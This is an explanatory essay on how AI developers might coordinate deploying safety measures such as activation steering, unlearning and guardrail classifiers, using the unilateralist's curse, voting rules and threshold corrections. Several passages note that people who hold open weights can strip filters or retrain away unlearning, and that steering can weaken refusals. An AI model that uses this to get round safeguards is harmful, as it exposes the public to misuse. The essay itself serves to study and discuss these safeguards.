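# How AI developers could coordinate the deployment of safety measures with uncertain side effects

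## Safety measures, their side effects, and disagreement among developers

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, keep changing the models and the software around them to make the models safer. These changes, called safety measures, may aim to keep a model from helping with a biological weapon or a computer break-in. Safety measures can also have harmful side effects. The model may lose useful knowledge, refuse dangerous requests less reliably than before, or turn away people with harmless questions. A developer seldom knows the full extent of a measure's side effects when it has to decide whether to deploy it.

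According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers apply different safeguards, and their technical approaches to reducing risk vary widely. Some of this variation is harmless, but problems arise when one developer is confident that a measure is safe, others doubt it, and the confident developer can deploy it anyway. Unilateral deployment means putting a measure into use on one's own judgement, without the agreement of the others.

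### How the measures work

Activation steering changes a language model's activations while it runs. These are long lists of numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, as it produces each word. To find the direction for a trait such as concision, a developer averages the activations from prompts that express it and subtracts the average from prompts that suppress it. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) write the steered activation as h′ = h + αnv, where h is the original activation at a chosen layer, v is the direction scaled to length one, n adjusts for differences between layers, and α sets the strength. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, don't change, and setting α to zero ends the intervention. A model steered towards concision can come across as less expert, and some kinds of steering weaken refusals.

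Unlearning changes a model's weights. The developer collects texts that contain the unwanted knowledge, called a forget set, and trains the finished model further so that it gets worse at predicting them. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making each correct next word less likely. Because this alone can ruin a model, researchers commonly add a second objective that preserves performance on a retain set of texts the model should still handle. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that only suppress its expression, and they discuss recent findings that many attempts at removal may only suppress it in practice. A plausible side effect is the loss of closely related, harmless knowledge. For example, a model that has lost the ability to attack a network may also be worse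 at defending one. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a known weakness of the standard methods. A developer that runs the model itself can restore the earlier weights if it kept them.

A guardrail checks requests and answers, and blocks, redirects or alters some of them. Its core is often a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that flags potentially harmful content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one used with Claude Fable 5, a model for general use. Anthropic wrote rules separating permitted from restricted biology, then trained the classifier on data built from those rules. When the classifier flags content, the system sends the request to a less capable model, a step called fallback. Part of a guardrail can also use the main model's internal activations. The production system in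 *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) first applies a linear probe, a simple test on those activations, and then a combination of a probe and a separate classifier. The expected side effect of a guardrail is false positives, harmless requests that it treats as harmful. The day after Fable 5's launch, "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The developer can switch off such a classifier or, as Anthropic did in August 2026, replace it on a live model.

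A developer can easily withdraw any of the three measures as long as the model stays on its servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, outside evaluators found it excessively sycophantic, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. The paper contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download and which was downloaded more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. If a developer publishes weights that unlearning has damaged, it can publish a repaired version later, but the old copies remain in use.

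Anyone who holds a published model's weights can trivially disable external filters, and presumably also any steering that the developer supplies as an add-on. Further training can undo unlearning too, though it takes more effort, and the people the developer meant to stop have the most reason to make that effort. Ordinary users will mostly run the copy they have, with the gaps in knowledge that unlearning left.

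Deploying a safety measure can be a serious mistake even if the measure is easy to switch off. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the philosophical paper behind much of what follows, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) note that undoing an action uses resources and that the damage may occur before anyone notices the problem. They add that some agents may keep undoing what others keep doing.

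### Why developers disagree

When one developer deploys a safety measure and another considers it but declines, they may have seen different test results, they may weigh the same harm differently, or they may have different goals. These reasons look much the same from outside, but they call for different remedies.

Test results differ partly because developers test for different things. Ong and colleagues observe that people usually check steering for side effects only after applying it, and only on a few metrics they chose themselves. Two teams that choose different metrics can easily reach different conclusions. Unlearning has a similar problem. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, draw on earlier work to warn that scores on standard benchmarks can stay high even though the model has lost knowledge close to the forgotten topic, and even knowledge far from it. A developer that ran only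 a general test of academic knowledge could therefore report in good faith that its measure was harmless, and miss damage that questions about adjoining topics might reveal. Some evidence is available only after deployment. The refusal rates in *Constitutional Classifiers++* come from the first week of live traffic, and a developer that is still deciding whether to deploy has no such figures for its own users.

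Pooling data should often help developers resolve disagreements of this sort, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that disagreement about a project's net value often remains after a thorough briefing and joint discussion. Developers of AI models may also disagree and all be right, because a measure that is harmless in one company's model may be harmful in another's. Su and colleagues found that, even on the texts it targeted, gradient ascent had more than twice the effect on one model that it had on another of similar size. When effects differ between models, the average of the developers' estimates does not estimate the effect on any particular model.

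Two developers can agree on how many harmless questions a classifier will block and how many dangerous ones it will catch, and still disagree about whether the tradeoff is worth it. More testing will not resolve that disagreement if it comes from different values. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected to frustrate legitimate users, but accepted this because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Understanding AI judged the model's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. This strictness may not reflect different values, because the same article attributes it to the model's unusual skill at hacking, and a developer with a less capable model might block less while caring just as much about misuse.

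Bostrom and colleagues assume agents who all act for the common good and disagree only about what serves it, but AI developers are also competitors. Safety and competitive motives are hard to separate in one of Fable 5's safeguards, which restricts help with building frontier language models. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it worries that such help might speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. It adds that using Claude to develop competing models already breaks its terms of service. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the motive may be partly safety and partly competition, and considers either legitimate.

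The first version of this safeguard was also hidden from users. According to the original wording, quoted by Willison (2026), it would have limited the model's effectiveness through methods that included steering vectors. After an outcry, Anthropic replaced it within two days with a visible fallback.

Commercial interests can also bias a developer's judgment. A company that loses customers to false positives has a reason to conclude that a guardrail is harmful. Any arrangement that relies on developers to report their honest estimates has to account for this incentive.

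### Five developers and one measure

In a hypothetical example, five developers, A to E, are considering the same safety measure. All of them want what is best for everyone affected, and they agree that deploying the measure gains 1 if it is harmless and loses 4 if it is harmful. They disagree only about p, the chance that it is harmless. The expected value of deploying it is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 0.80.

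| Developer | Chance that the measure is harmless | Expected value of deploying | Choice when acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | +0.75 | deploy |
| B | 0.90 | +0.50 | deploy |
| C | 0.75 | −0.25 | hold back |
| D | 0.70 | −0.50 | hold back |
| E | 0.50 | −1.50 | hold back |
| Group average | 0.76 | −0.20 | |

A and B would each deploy the measure. But at the group's average estimate of 0.76, the expected value is −0.20, so if the five opinions deserve equal trust, no one should deploy it. If each developer follows its own estimate, the measure will be deployed anyway, because it takes only one optimistic developer to do so. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many well-meaning agents can take an action alone, the group takes it too often.

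The proviso about equal trust matters because, if A has run far better tests than the rest, its 0.95 may be a better estimate than the average. The example also assumes that all five are estimating the same fact about the measure, and that the harm extends beyond the users of whichever developer deploys it.

The verdict also depends on the size of the loss. The loss might be 2 instead of 4, either because the developers mind the harm less or because they could withdraw the measure before it did its full damage. The threshold would then fall to two-thirds, D and C would join A and B in favouring deployment, and the group's average would also favour it, at +0.28. A difference in values or in ease of withdrawal can thus produce the same behaviour as a difference in test results, so an observer cannot infer a developer's estimate from its decision.

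Not deploying the measure also has a downside, because the risk it addresses remains. The table assigns this present situation a value of zero. At the group's average estimate, holding back means a 0.76 chance of forgoing a gain of 1 and a 0.24 chance of avoiding a loss of 4, so the developers give up an expected gain of 0.76 to avoid an expected loss of 0.96. This margin is narrow enough that deployment would be the better choice if the measure removed about a quarter more risk than they supposed, raising its gain above roughly 1.26.

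For some models, the remaining risk is serious. Fable 5 shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5, a version for vetted partners that lacks the same safeguards. Anthropic believes that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers seeking chemical or biological weapons. At launch, Anthropic could either release Fable 5 immediately with a crude classifier or delay general access while it built a better one, which it estimated would take weeks or months.

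There are three views on who should decide whether A and B may go ahead. The first is that the group should decide. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which developers should act alone less often, by enough to remove the group's bias, for instance by accepting a majority vote. The second is that each developer should be free to act on its own judgement, because such action does more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends this claim for unilateral action in general. The third is that developers should agree on a procedure and follow its results. The procedure would consist of common tests, notice to other developers, and gradual release, in which a measure first reaches a small share of use and spreads only if no harm appears.

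## The case for waiting until the group agrees

The unilateralist's curse arises even if each developer is as likely to underestimate a measure's value as to overestimate it. When any developer can deploy a measure alone, the developer with the most favourable estimate decides whether it is deployed, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

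Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. In the early 1970s three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, noticed that companies that had won auctions for US oil leases were earning surprisingly low returns. UNSW's *Dissecting the Nobel* (2020) explains that the highest bid reflected the most optimistic estimate of the oil in the ground, while the true amount was probably closer to the average estimate. An oil company that overbids bears the loss itself, but when a developer deploys a harmful safety measure, the harm may reach people beyond its own users.

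### How the chance of a mistake grows with the group

Suppose N developers are considering the same measure. Nobody knows its true value to everyone, V*, which counts both the risk it removes and its side effects. Each developer's estimate is V* plus a random error d, independent of the other developers' errors. F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x.

If the measure is harmful, V* is below zero, and a developer wrongly favours it when the developer's error lifts the estimate above zero. That happens with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). All N developers avoid this mistake with probability F(−V*)^N, so the chance that at least one of them deploys the harmful measure is 1 − F(−V*)^N.

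Suppose developers' errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so that one unit of value is the typical size of an error. A single developer would then wrongly deploy a measure with V* = −1 about 16% of the time. Even if every developer is just as careful, the chance that at least one deploys it rises to 29% with two developers, just under 50% with four, 58% with five, and 82% with ten.

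The result also depends on how bad the measure is. With five developers, a measure worth −0.5 goes ahead 84% of the time and one worth −2 only 11%. The expected damage (the chance of deployment times the size of the loss) peaks near −1, where the harm is serious but still small enough for one team in six to miss. Much worse measures do less expected damage because they are rarely deployed. In the working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the chance of a mistake approaches certainty as the group grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the measure is worse than that limit, in which case nobody deploys it.

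Having many independent developers makes it more likely that a good measure gets used. A measure worth +1 stays unused only if all five developers badly underestimate it, which happens about once in ten thousand cases.

### Majorities, vetoes and everything between

A majority can be very reliable even when individual errors make the group's highest estimate unreliable. Condorcet proved a version of this in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the conditions. The voters choose between two options, each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and they are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the (odd) number of voters grows. Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of this theorem. They loosely describe the theorem as a claim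 about the group's average estimate. It concerns yes-or-no votes, but averages do well too.

The table applies several rules to five developers with the errors described above.

| Rule | Chance of deploying a harmful measure (V* = −1) | Chance of missing a good measure (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may deploy | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any two together may deploy | 18% | 0.3% |
| Three of five must agree | 3% | 3% |
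| Four of five must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| Every developer has a veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| One chosen developer decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| The group acts on its average estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |

If every developer has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group misses good measures as often as it would deploy bad ones if any developer could act alone. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes a unanimity requirement as the curse in reverse, and Bostrom and colleagues extend their principle to cover agents who can spoil an initiative alone. Their example is the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution. Some vetoes there serve national interests, but others may reflect an honest difference over what would do good. An industry body that adopted a shared safety classifier only by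 consensus would have the same weakness, so the case for waiting supports waiting until most of the group agrees, rather than all of it.

The advantage of a majority vote in the table depends on how many proposed measures are harmful. If harmful measures worth −1 and good ones worth +1 are equally common, voting produces far fewer mistakes than letting anyone deploy. If fewer than about one in nineteen is harmful, letting anyone deploy produces fewer mistakes, because the vote then mostly blocks good measures. Someone who thinks developers rarely propose a bad safety measure can therefore accept the mathematics and still reject the vote.

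In the earlier example of five developers with estimates from 0.95 down to 0.50, a vote would go three to two against deployment, and the average estimate gives the same answer. The two rules can also give different answers. If C's estimate were 0.81 instead of 0.75, the measure would pass a vote, but the average would be 0.77, below the 0.80 needed. A vote gives E's deep doubt the same weight as D's milder doubt. Bostrom and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a majority vote effectively follows the middle estimate, which a single extreme estimate can't move far. It is a disadvantage when the developer with the extreme estimate has found something the others missed, which is one reason to look at the evidence before voting.

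### When every developer makes the same mistake

All of these figures depend on errors being independent. If the five developers rely on the same flawed test and read its result in the same way, they all make the same error, and the chance of deploying the harmful measure is about 16% under every rule in the table. The curse disappears because no developer's estimate is more optimistic than the others', but so does the benefit of voting. Worse, the vote would be unanimous, which an observer might mistake for strong confirmation.

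In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) analyze the less extreme case in which people share evidence but interpret it separately. They imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit. The observer should infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the observer would learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten. Dietrich and List prove that, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches but can't exceed the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

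Suppose a shared benchmark favors the wrong decision 10% of the time, and each developer has an 84% chance of interpreting it as an ideal observer would. One developer alone would be wrong about 23% of the time. A majority of five would be wrong about 13% of the time, but adding more voters could not reduce the error rate below 10%.

Keeping the developers apart doesn't solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never influence one another can still make correlated errors, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. AI developers plausibly share all three. If five companies check an unlearning method with the same general knowledge test, and that test can't detect the loss of neighbouring knowledge, five favourable votes provide little more evidence than one. Bostrom and colleagues reply in a note that majority voting tolerates some correlation.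 That holds for the models they cite, where each new voter adds some new evidence, but here the extra voters may add none.

Developers may also share a bias, which can make voting worse than individual choice. For example, they may systematically underrate guardrails because false positives drive customers away. Suppose all five estimates are too low by 1, on top of the random errors. A majority vote then misses a good measure worth +1 half the time, whereas free individual choice misses it only 3% of the time. Individual choice would still let through a measure worth −1 in 11% of cases, against almost none under the vote, but it makes far fewer mistakes overall. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the curse can usefully offset pessimism. They suggest that such situations may be rare, but that claim needs evidence for guardrails with an obvious commercial cost.

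### Sharing evidence before deciding

Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply with the principle of conformity: sharing data and reasoning, correcting one's own estimate, and deferring to the group on how to act.

The natural first step is for developers to share what they know. In their model, developers who pool all their information are in effect acting on the average estimate, which has the lowest combined error rate in the table. For an activation-steering measure, developer A could give the others its steering vector, the prompts it tested and the results on each, and developer E could explain which failure it fears. A might then discover that its tests never checked whether the steered model still refuses dangerous requests, or E might discover that A had already ruled out the failure E feared.

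The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational agents can't go on disagreeing if they start from the same prior beliefs and have common knowledge of one another's current estimates and rationality. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such talks will end in agreement, because developers won't usually meet its conditions. They begin with different beliefs about how models behave, and a company with a commercial stake may not report its honest estimate.

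Sharing also takes time and money, and the parties may not know who else is considering the measure. Sometimes the information is dangerous to share. To explain why a safety classifier needs tightening, a developer may have to describe the prompts that get past it, and a list of those prompts would help an attacker. The developer could share only error rates, but then the others would have to accept part of the evidence without checking it.

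### Correcting one's own estimate

A developer can also allow for the curse without talking to anyone. Sensible bidders do this at auctions by offering less than they estimate an item is worth, which is called bid shading. They consider what the item is probably worth if their bid is the highest, because their bid matters only in that case.

Developer A faces the equivalent question of what the measure is worth if A is the most optimistic of the five and the other four have decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate a threshold, the estimated value above which an agent should act. They assume that the true values of initiatives follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1, and that each agent's error has the same distribution. They also assume that the errors are independent, that the agents know all this and how many of them there are, and that they all use the same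 threshold. The best threshold is zero for a single agent, 0.54 for two and 1 for four, so each of four agents should act only if the measure looks better than neutral by at least one standard deviation of that agent's error.

The same formula gives a threshold of about 1.13 for five developers. If all five used this threshold, someone would deploy a measure worth −1 about 8% of the time, instead of 58%, and the group would miss a measure worth +1 about 5% of the time. The developers would get most of the benefit of a vote without having to communicate. In practice, a developer might apply a higher threshold to measures it deploys alone than to measures the group has reviewed.

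Developers that vote should vote on their plain estimates, without also raising the threshold for voting in favour. If each of the five required an estimate above 1.13 before voting in favour, a majority vote would reject a measure worth +1 about 60% of the time.

The threshold also assumes that the other developers have considered the measure. If D and E never looked at it, their inaction is not evidence about its value, and A should count fewer rivals when setting its threshold. A often can't tell whether they looked. Bostrom and colleagues list further obstacles: real agents have different prior beliefs and overlapping information, they may not know the size of the group, and the value of a measure can seldom be measured on a single scale.

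People disagree about how much ordinary rationality would help. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse applies only to agents who naively follow their own impressions. In its model, each of n agents receives a private signal, good or bad, that is correct with probability p, and harmful and beneficial actions are equally likely. If everyone follows their signal, an agent with a good signal makes a difference only when the other n − 1 agents all have bad ones. In that case, the chance that the action is beneficial is 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2)). For five developers whose signals are correct 75% of the time, the chance is 1 in 28, so a rational developer with a good signal would hold back.

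Never acting isn't a stable policy either. If nobody ever deploys, the others' inaction carries no information, so a developer with a good signal should trust that signal. The post's solution is for agents to act on a good signal only some of the time. With signals of this quality, each agent would do so about 15% of the time in a group of fifteen and, by the same formula, about 43% of the time in a group of five. The group of five would then deploy a harmful measure in 43% of cases, compared with 76% under naive choice, and miss a good measure in 14%. A majority vote would be wrong in only 10% of cases, whether the measure was harmful or good. The post describes rational agents acting alone as "still rather lousy" and recommends collaboration, so it narrows Bostrom and colleagues' claim more than it contradicts it.

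The evidence on whether people make the correction is mixed. The post cites a 2003 study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues, which found impressively rational bidding by firms. But in a laboratory experiment that Holt and Sherman published in 1994, people overbid when winning was bad news about the value of the prize. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), a theoretical paper on such errors, reports that they bid 3.78 on average in a design that created this winner's curse, where fully rational bidders would have offered about 3.00, and 2.03 in a design with no curse, where the rational bid was 2.00. So the participants bid sensibly unless they had to infer something from winning. AI developers are firms with expert staff, which may make them more like the auction bidders, but oil companies had expert staff too, and they overbid until someone pointed out the pattern.

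Altruistic developers don't have to police one another for the correction to work. Armstrong proves that if identical agents with the same aims can't communicate, their best shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them could improve the outcome by departing from it alone. The proof depends on the shared aims. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which the competitors also want private gains. A catastrophe would hurt each competitor equally whether it led or followed, so the damage doesn't affect its choice between the two, although a planner acting for everyone would count it. A developer that expects a commercial advantage from a safety measure, and expects rivals to deploy it anyway, could ignore the side effects for the same reason, and asking it to correct its estimate for random error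 would not help.

### Deferring in action

The remaining way to comply lets A and B go on thinking that the measure is harmless, as long as they don't deploy it against the group's decision. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Almost any rule that names a single decision-maker would remove the bias, even one that let the tallest person decide. But the table shows that one developer deciding for all is wrong 16% of the time, and nothing protects the others from its particular biases. Bostrom and colleagues prefer three other norms, which they suggest could be combined.

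One option is to defer to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, if the unilateralist's curse would disappear when everyone did so. After two studies that some people thought could help in developing biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and to take outside advice. The agreement had no legal force but may still have worked. For safety measures, a developer following this norm would obey an applicable law or industry standard even if its own tests seemed a better guide. The norm gives little guidance where no such rule exists, and national laws can recreate the problem between countries, because the most permissive country then decides whether a measure is deployed.

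Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks that institutions already limit the curse in much of ordinary life. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should nearly always pass it on, because many later stages of development exist to catch such problems. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three groups. He adds that a large technology company can roll out an innovation to many people at once. By his reasoning, a developer has the most reason to wait for the group's agreement when nobody else will check a safety measure before it reaches those people.

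Where no institution exists, the agents can create one. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. A pause on a safety measure differs in that the danger it addresses continues in the meantime. Developers that agreed to wait before deploying a biology classifier would therefore also need to set a date for deciding whether to deploy it.

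Bostrom and colleagues' second norm is that those able to act should decide by majority vote. Each agent should press for the vote, accept the result and encourage others to do the same. An unlearning method's effects can differ from model to model, so the five developers might first agree on which version and models the vote covers. They would then share their results and vote on whether removing the dangerous knowledge justifies losing harmless knowledge.

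Under the third norm, an imagined vote, a developer deploys only if it judges that most of those able to act would be in favour. This needs no meeting, which matters if competition law limits what rivals may decide together. It works as well as a real vote if the developer predicts the others' votes correctly. People tend to overestimate how many share their opinions, so A might imagine a majority that isn't there. The norm still restrains A if A realises that it is more optimistic than most of the group. Public information can help A realise this. If four rivals have published reasons for rejecting a similar guardrail, A can roughly predict the vote.

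### Who votes, and who may ignore the result

A vote among the developers able to deploy a measure is easy to organise, but those developers can be a biased sample. Some companies may lack the measure because they considered it early, thought it a bad idea and never built it. Leaving them out removes some of the best-informed opponents. A vote on a classifier that blocks biology questions could therefore arguably include any developer with the expertise to judge it, even one that has no such classifier ready.

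There is also a moral argument for a wider vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents, two of whom favour an initiative that almost all of the millions of people affected would reject. The people affected by a biology classifier include researchers who would lose a useful tool and members of the public whom the classifier might protect from an attack. These groups could well disagree, and a vote of developers alone would represent both only indirectly. But outsiders may lack information that nobody can safely give them, such as which dangerous procedures the model can explain. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that insiders could ask themselves how outsiders would vote if they had this information. This is a weaker safeguard than a real vote because the developers would have to guess what outsiders would choose.

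A harder case is a developer that wants a vote but intends to deploy regardless of the result. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of five nations considering a project to alter the climate. Four agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see two reasons to exclude the fifth nation from the vote. It would influence the others' choices without giving up any of its own freedom, which seems unfair, and losing its vote might encourage it to commit to abiding by the result.

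Under the earlier assumptions, if four developers follow the majority and the fifth follows its own estimate, the chance that someone deploys a measure worth −1 rises from 3% to 17%. That is still far below the 58% chance when each developer decides alone, so a partial agreement is worth having. Excluding the fifth developer from the vote doesn't change the 17% if the measure still needs three votes. If the fifth developer favours the measure, it deploys regardless of the vote, and if it opposes the measure, three of the other four must vote yes either way. But when the fifth developer wrongly favours the measure, excluding it reduces the chance that the other four also deploy from 12% to 1.4%.

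A developer can sincerely promise to abide by the vote and still change its mind after losing. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a study of how agreements form and dissolve, observes that every party must sign to form an agreement, but a single party can usually withdraw, as the Paris Agreement on climate change allows. Only an outside enforcer, such as a court or a contract backed by collateral, can hold a party that wants to leave. Without one, the vote binds A and B only as long as they prefer keeping the agreement to deploying the measure they want.

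## The case for letting each developer decide

A developer that loses a vote and deploys its safety measure anyway may turn out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed the principle of conformity, acknowledge that if one "backtests" it on history, it is not at all clear that following it would have made things better. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed.

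### The record of people who acted alone

One example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most people with clearance to read the documents presumably thought that a leak would do no good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and deferred to the result, he would have kept quiet.

David Hornbein goes further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a 2020 LessWrong essay. He points out that the 2013 version of the paper conceded that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Catholic Church and stop promoting the theory that the Earth orbits the Sun. He adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and others as examples of people who did good by acting alone. In his view, people already have plenty of reasons to hold back, including the urge to conform, loyalty to friends,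 the punishment of dissenters and, above all, the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. He thinks a general principle of conformity would add another. He wants people who oppose an action to argue from the specific harm they expect.

Bostrom and colleagues reply first that people may remember the successes better than the failures. As an example of a failure, they cite Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. But the successes may be more memorable because they were larger, and a few large successes can outweigh many small failures. Nobody has a full count of either, so this reply weakens the historical objection without refuting it.

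Their second reply is that the result depends on who counts as a peer, since many people outside the government might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. This defends the principle in his case but also makes it easier to evade, because a developer that loses a vote can usually imagine a wider group that would have supported its choice.

The third reply is the most convincing. Acting alone may have done good in the past because people were far too deferential, and the unilateralist's curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people are now less overly deferential, at least in science, where they win honours and prizes for being original and first. AI companies also gain from being first, except with a guardrail that annoys customers.

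Some of the famous cases also don't fit the curse, which concerns people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. A commenter on Hornbein's essay makes this point about Galileo and Ellsberg, and it applies even more clearly to Schindler and Tubman, whose opponents had entirely different goals. Hornbein's example of Ignaz Semmelweis fits better, because he and the doctors who rejected his advice to disinfect their hands presumably all wanted their patients to live. Semmelweis could try the practice on his own wards, count the deaths and stop if it did harm.

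Hornbein makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where he thinks people understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. But altruists sometimes act alone there too. Bostrom and colleagues describe how staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

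The historical objection is enough to reject a blanket rule against acting alone. It is a much weaker reason for a developer to deploy a particular safety measure over its peers' objections, because the historical record doesn't show how often people in that position were right.

### When someone else catches the mistake

Armstrong's 2016 response to the paper is a better guide to individual cases. Armstrong accepts the argument for the curse and asks where it matters in practice. He thinks a single city is very unlikely to start a geoengineering project over the objections of the rest of the world, because countries have learned to negotiate such things, and negotiating makes them share their information and estimates.

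He argues that acting against majority opinion is useful in markets even when the majority is usually right. A market society needs innovators to pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most of those ideas probably are. The curse is a fair warning to each entrepreneur, who will probably fail, but it doesn't show that society would be better off with fewer attempts. Courts, politics and academia also use people's biases by setting those biases against one another.

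This suggests letting a developer try a safety measure that its rivals consider useless, provided that users, outside testers or the developer itself will catch a bad result. The comparison with entrepreneurs works only if a failure mainly harms those who chose the risk. When a start-up fails, its investors lose their money, but a steering method that weakens refusals could help an attacker harm people who never used the model.

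Armstrong doesn't extend this tolerance to cases like leaded petrol, which spread in the 1920s, when governments had no effective way to detect and control pollution. For new technologies, he considers the risk low if regulators or the manufacturer can quickly deal with a problem. He thinks small companies have less need to worry about the curse, because regulators can more easily remove their products afterwards. He says a large technology company should take the curse into account rather than rely on its "own naïve initial judgement", though it may still go ahead.

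A defender of individual choice can accept that condition. Each developer would still make the final decision but would apply the higher threshold for acting alone, which brings most of the benefit of a vote.

### What a developer knows about its own model

The remaining arguments are general arguments for individual choice, applied here to what researchers have found about models. Nobody seems to have made them about safety measures in particular.

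A developer can test a measure on its own model, which its rivals usually can't, and results from their models don't carry over reliably. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods for steering models, using up to 36 models from 14 families. One method, DoLa, favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer of the model and the final one. Like activation steering, it changes the output without retraining, but it doesn't add a direction to the activations.

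Da Silva and colleagues measured how DoLa changed ten models' accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness. Accuracy rose in two models, fell in three and stayed the same in five, even though the researchers used the best settings they found for each. It rose from 26% to 32% for the original Llama 7B and fell from 44% to 39% for Qwen 2 72B. A developer that relied on the published results for Llama could have made its own model less truthful.

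Researchers have seen similar differences with activation steering itself. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (Bas and Novak, 2025) cites earlier findings that larger models aren't necessarily easier to steer and that steering towards some concepts has the opposite of the intended effect.

Side effects also vary between models. Ong and colleagues steered about fifty behaviours, one at a time, in each of three open-weight models and measured how 67 behaviours changed. In all three, one pattern explained about 64% of the variation. Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, and other behaviours shifted with that change in style. But the behaviours that had the most effect on others differed from model to model. In Qwen2.5-7B, changes in safety behaviours, such as strictness in refusing, were largely part of the common pattern, whereas in the two Gemma models they came mostly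 from other interactions. A team that had worked only with Gemma could therefore underestimate how much a change in style would affect refusals in Qwen.

These differences justify giving a developer's own tests extra weight, but not all the weight. Suppose that a measure's value varies between models about as much as test results typically differ from the true value, and that the developers know nothing else about the measure. The best estimate for A's model gives A's own result 60% of the weight and each of the other four results 10%. If the measure had the same value in every model, each result would get 20%. If the values in the earlier table of five developers are taken as test results, A's estimate falls from +0.75 to about +0.28, which still supports deployment, while the plain average of −0.20 does not.

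One objection is that knowing a model well doesn't make a company impartial. A company with a commercial reason to deploy may interpret its superior evidence selectively, and outsiders without access to the model can't easily check. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a study in which shared constraints can reduce the pressure on firms to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. The study also found that restricting firms' resources can sometimes make safety worse, so it supports only some common rules.

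A developer's local knowledge is also incomplete. The developer can measure how many biology questions its classifier blocks, but it has no special insight into how many attackers would otherwise succeed or how much the public would suffer if they did. Local knowledge is therefore a strong argument for letting developers decide about effects limited to their own users, and a good reason not to make every company adopt the same steering vector. It is a much weaker argument when the disagreement is about harm to everyone else.

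### What developers can learn from variety

If each developer chooses its own measures, the group tries more of them and can copy the best. Suppose five developers try five different measures whose true values vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1. The best of the five should be about 1.16 above average. If all five developers then adopt it, the gain could make up for several poor attempts.

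Developers first have to identify the best measure, however, and the lead of the one that tests best will often be partly luck. If test errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the apparent winner will look 1.64 better than average but will really be only 0.82 better. If the developers use different tests, so that the errors are three times as large, the real advantage falls to 0.37, and trying a variety of measures produces much less useful knowledge.

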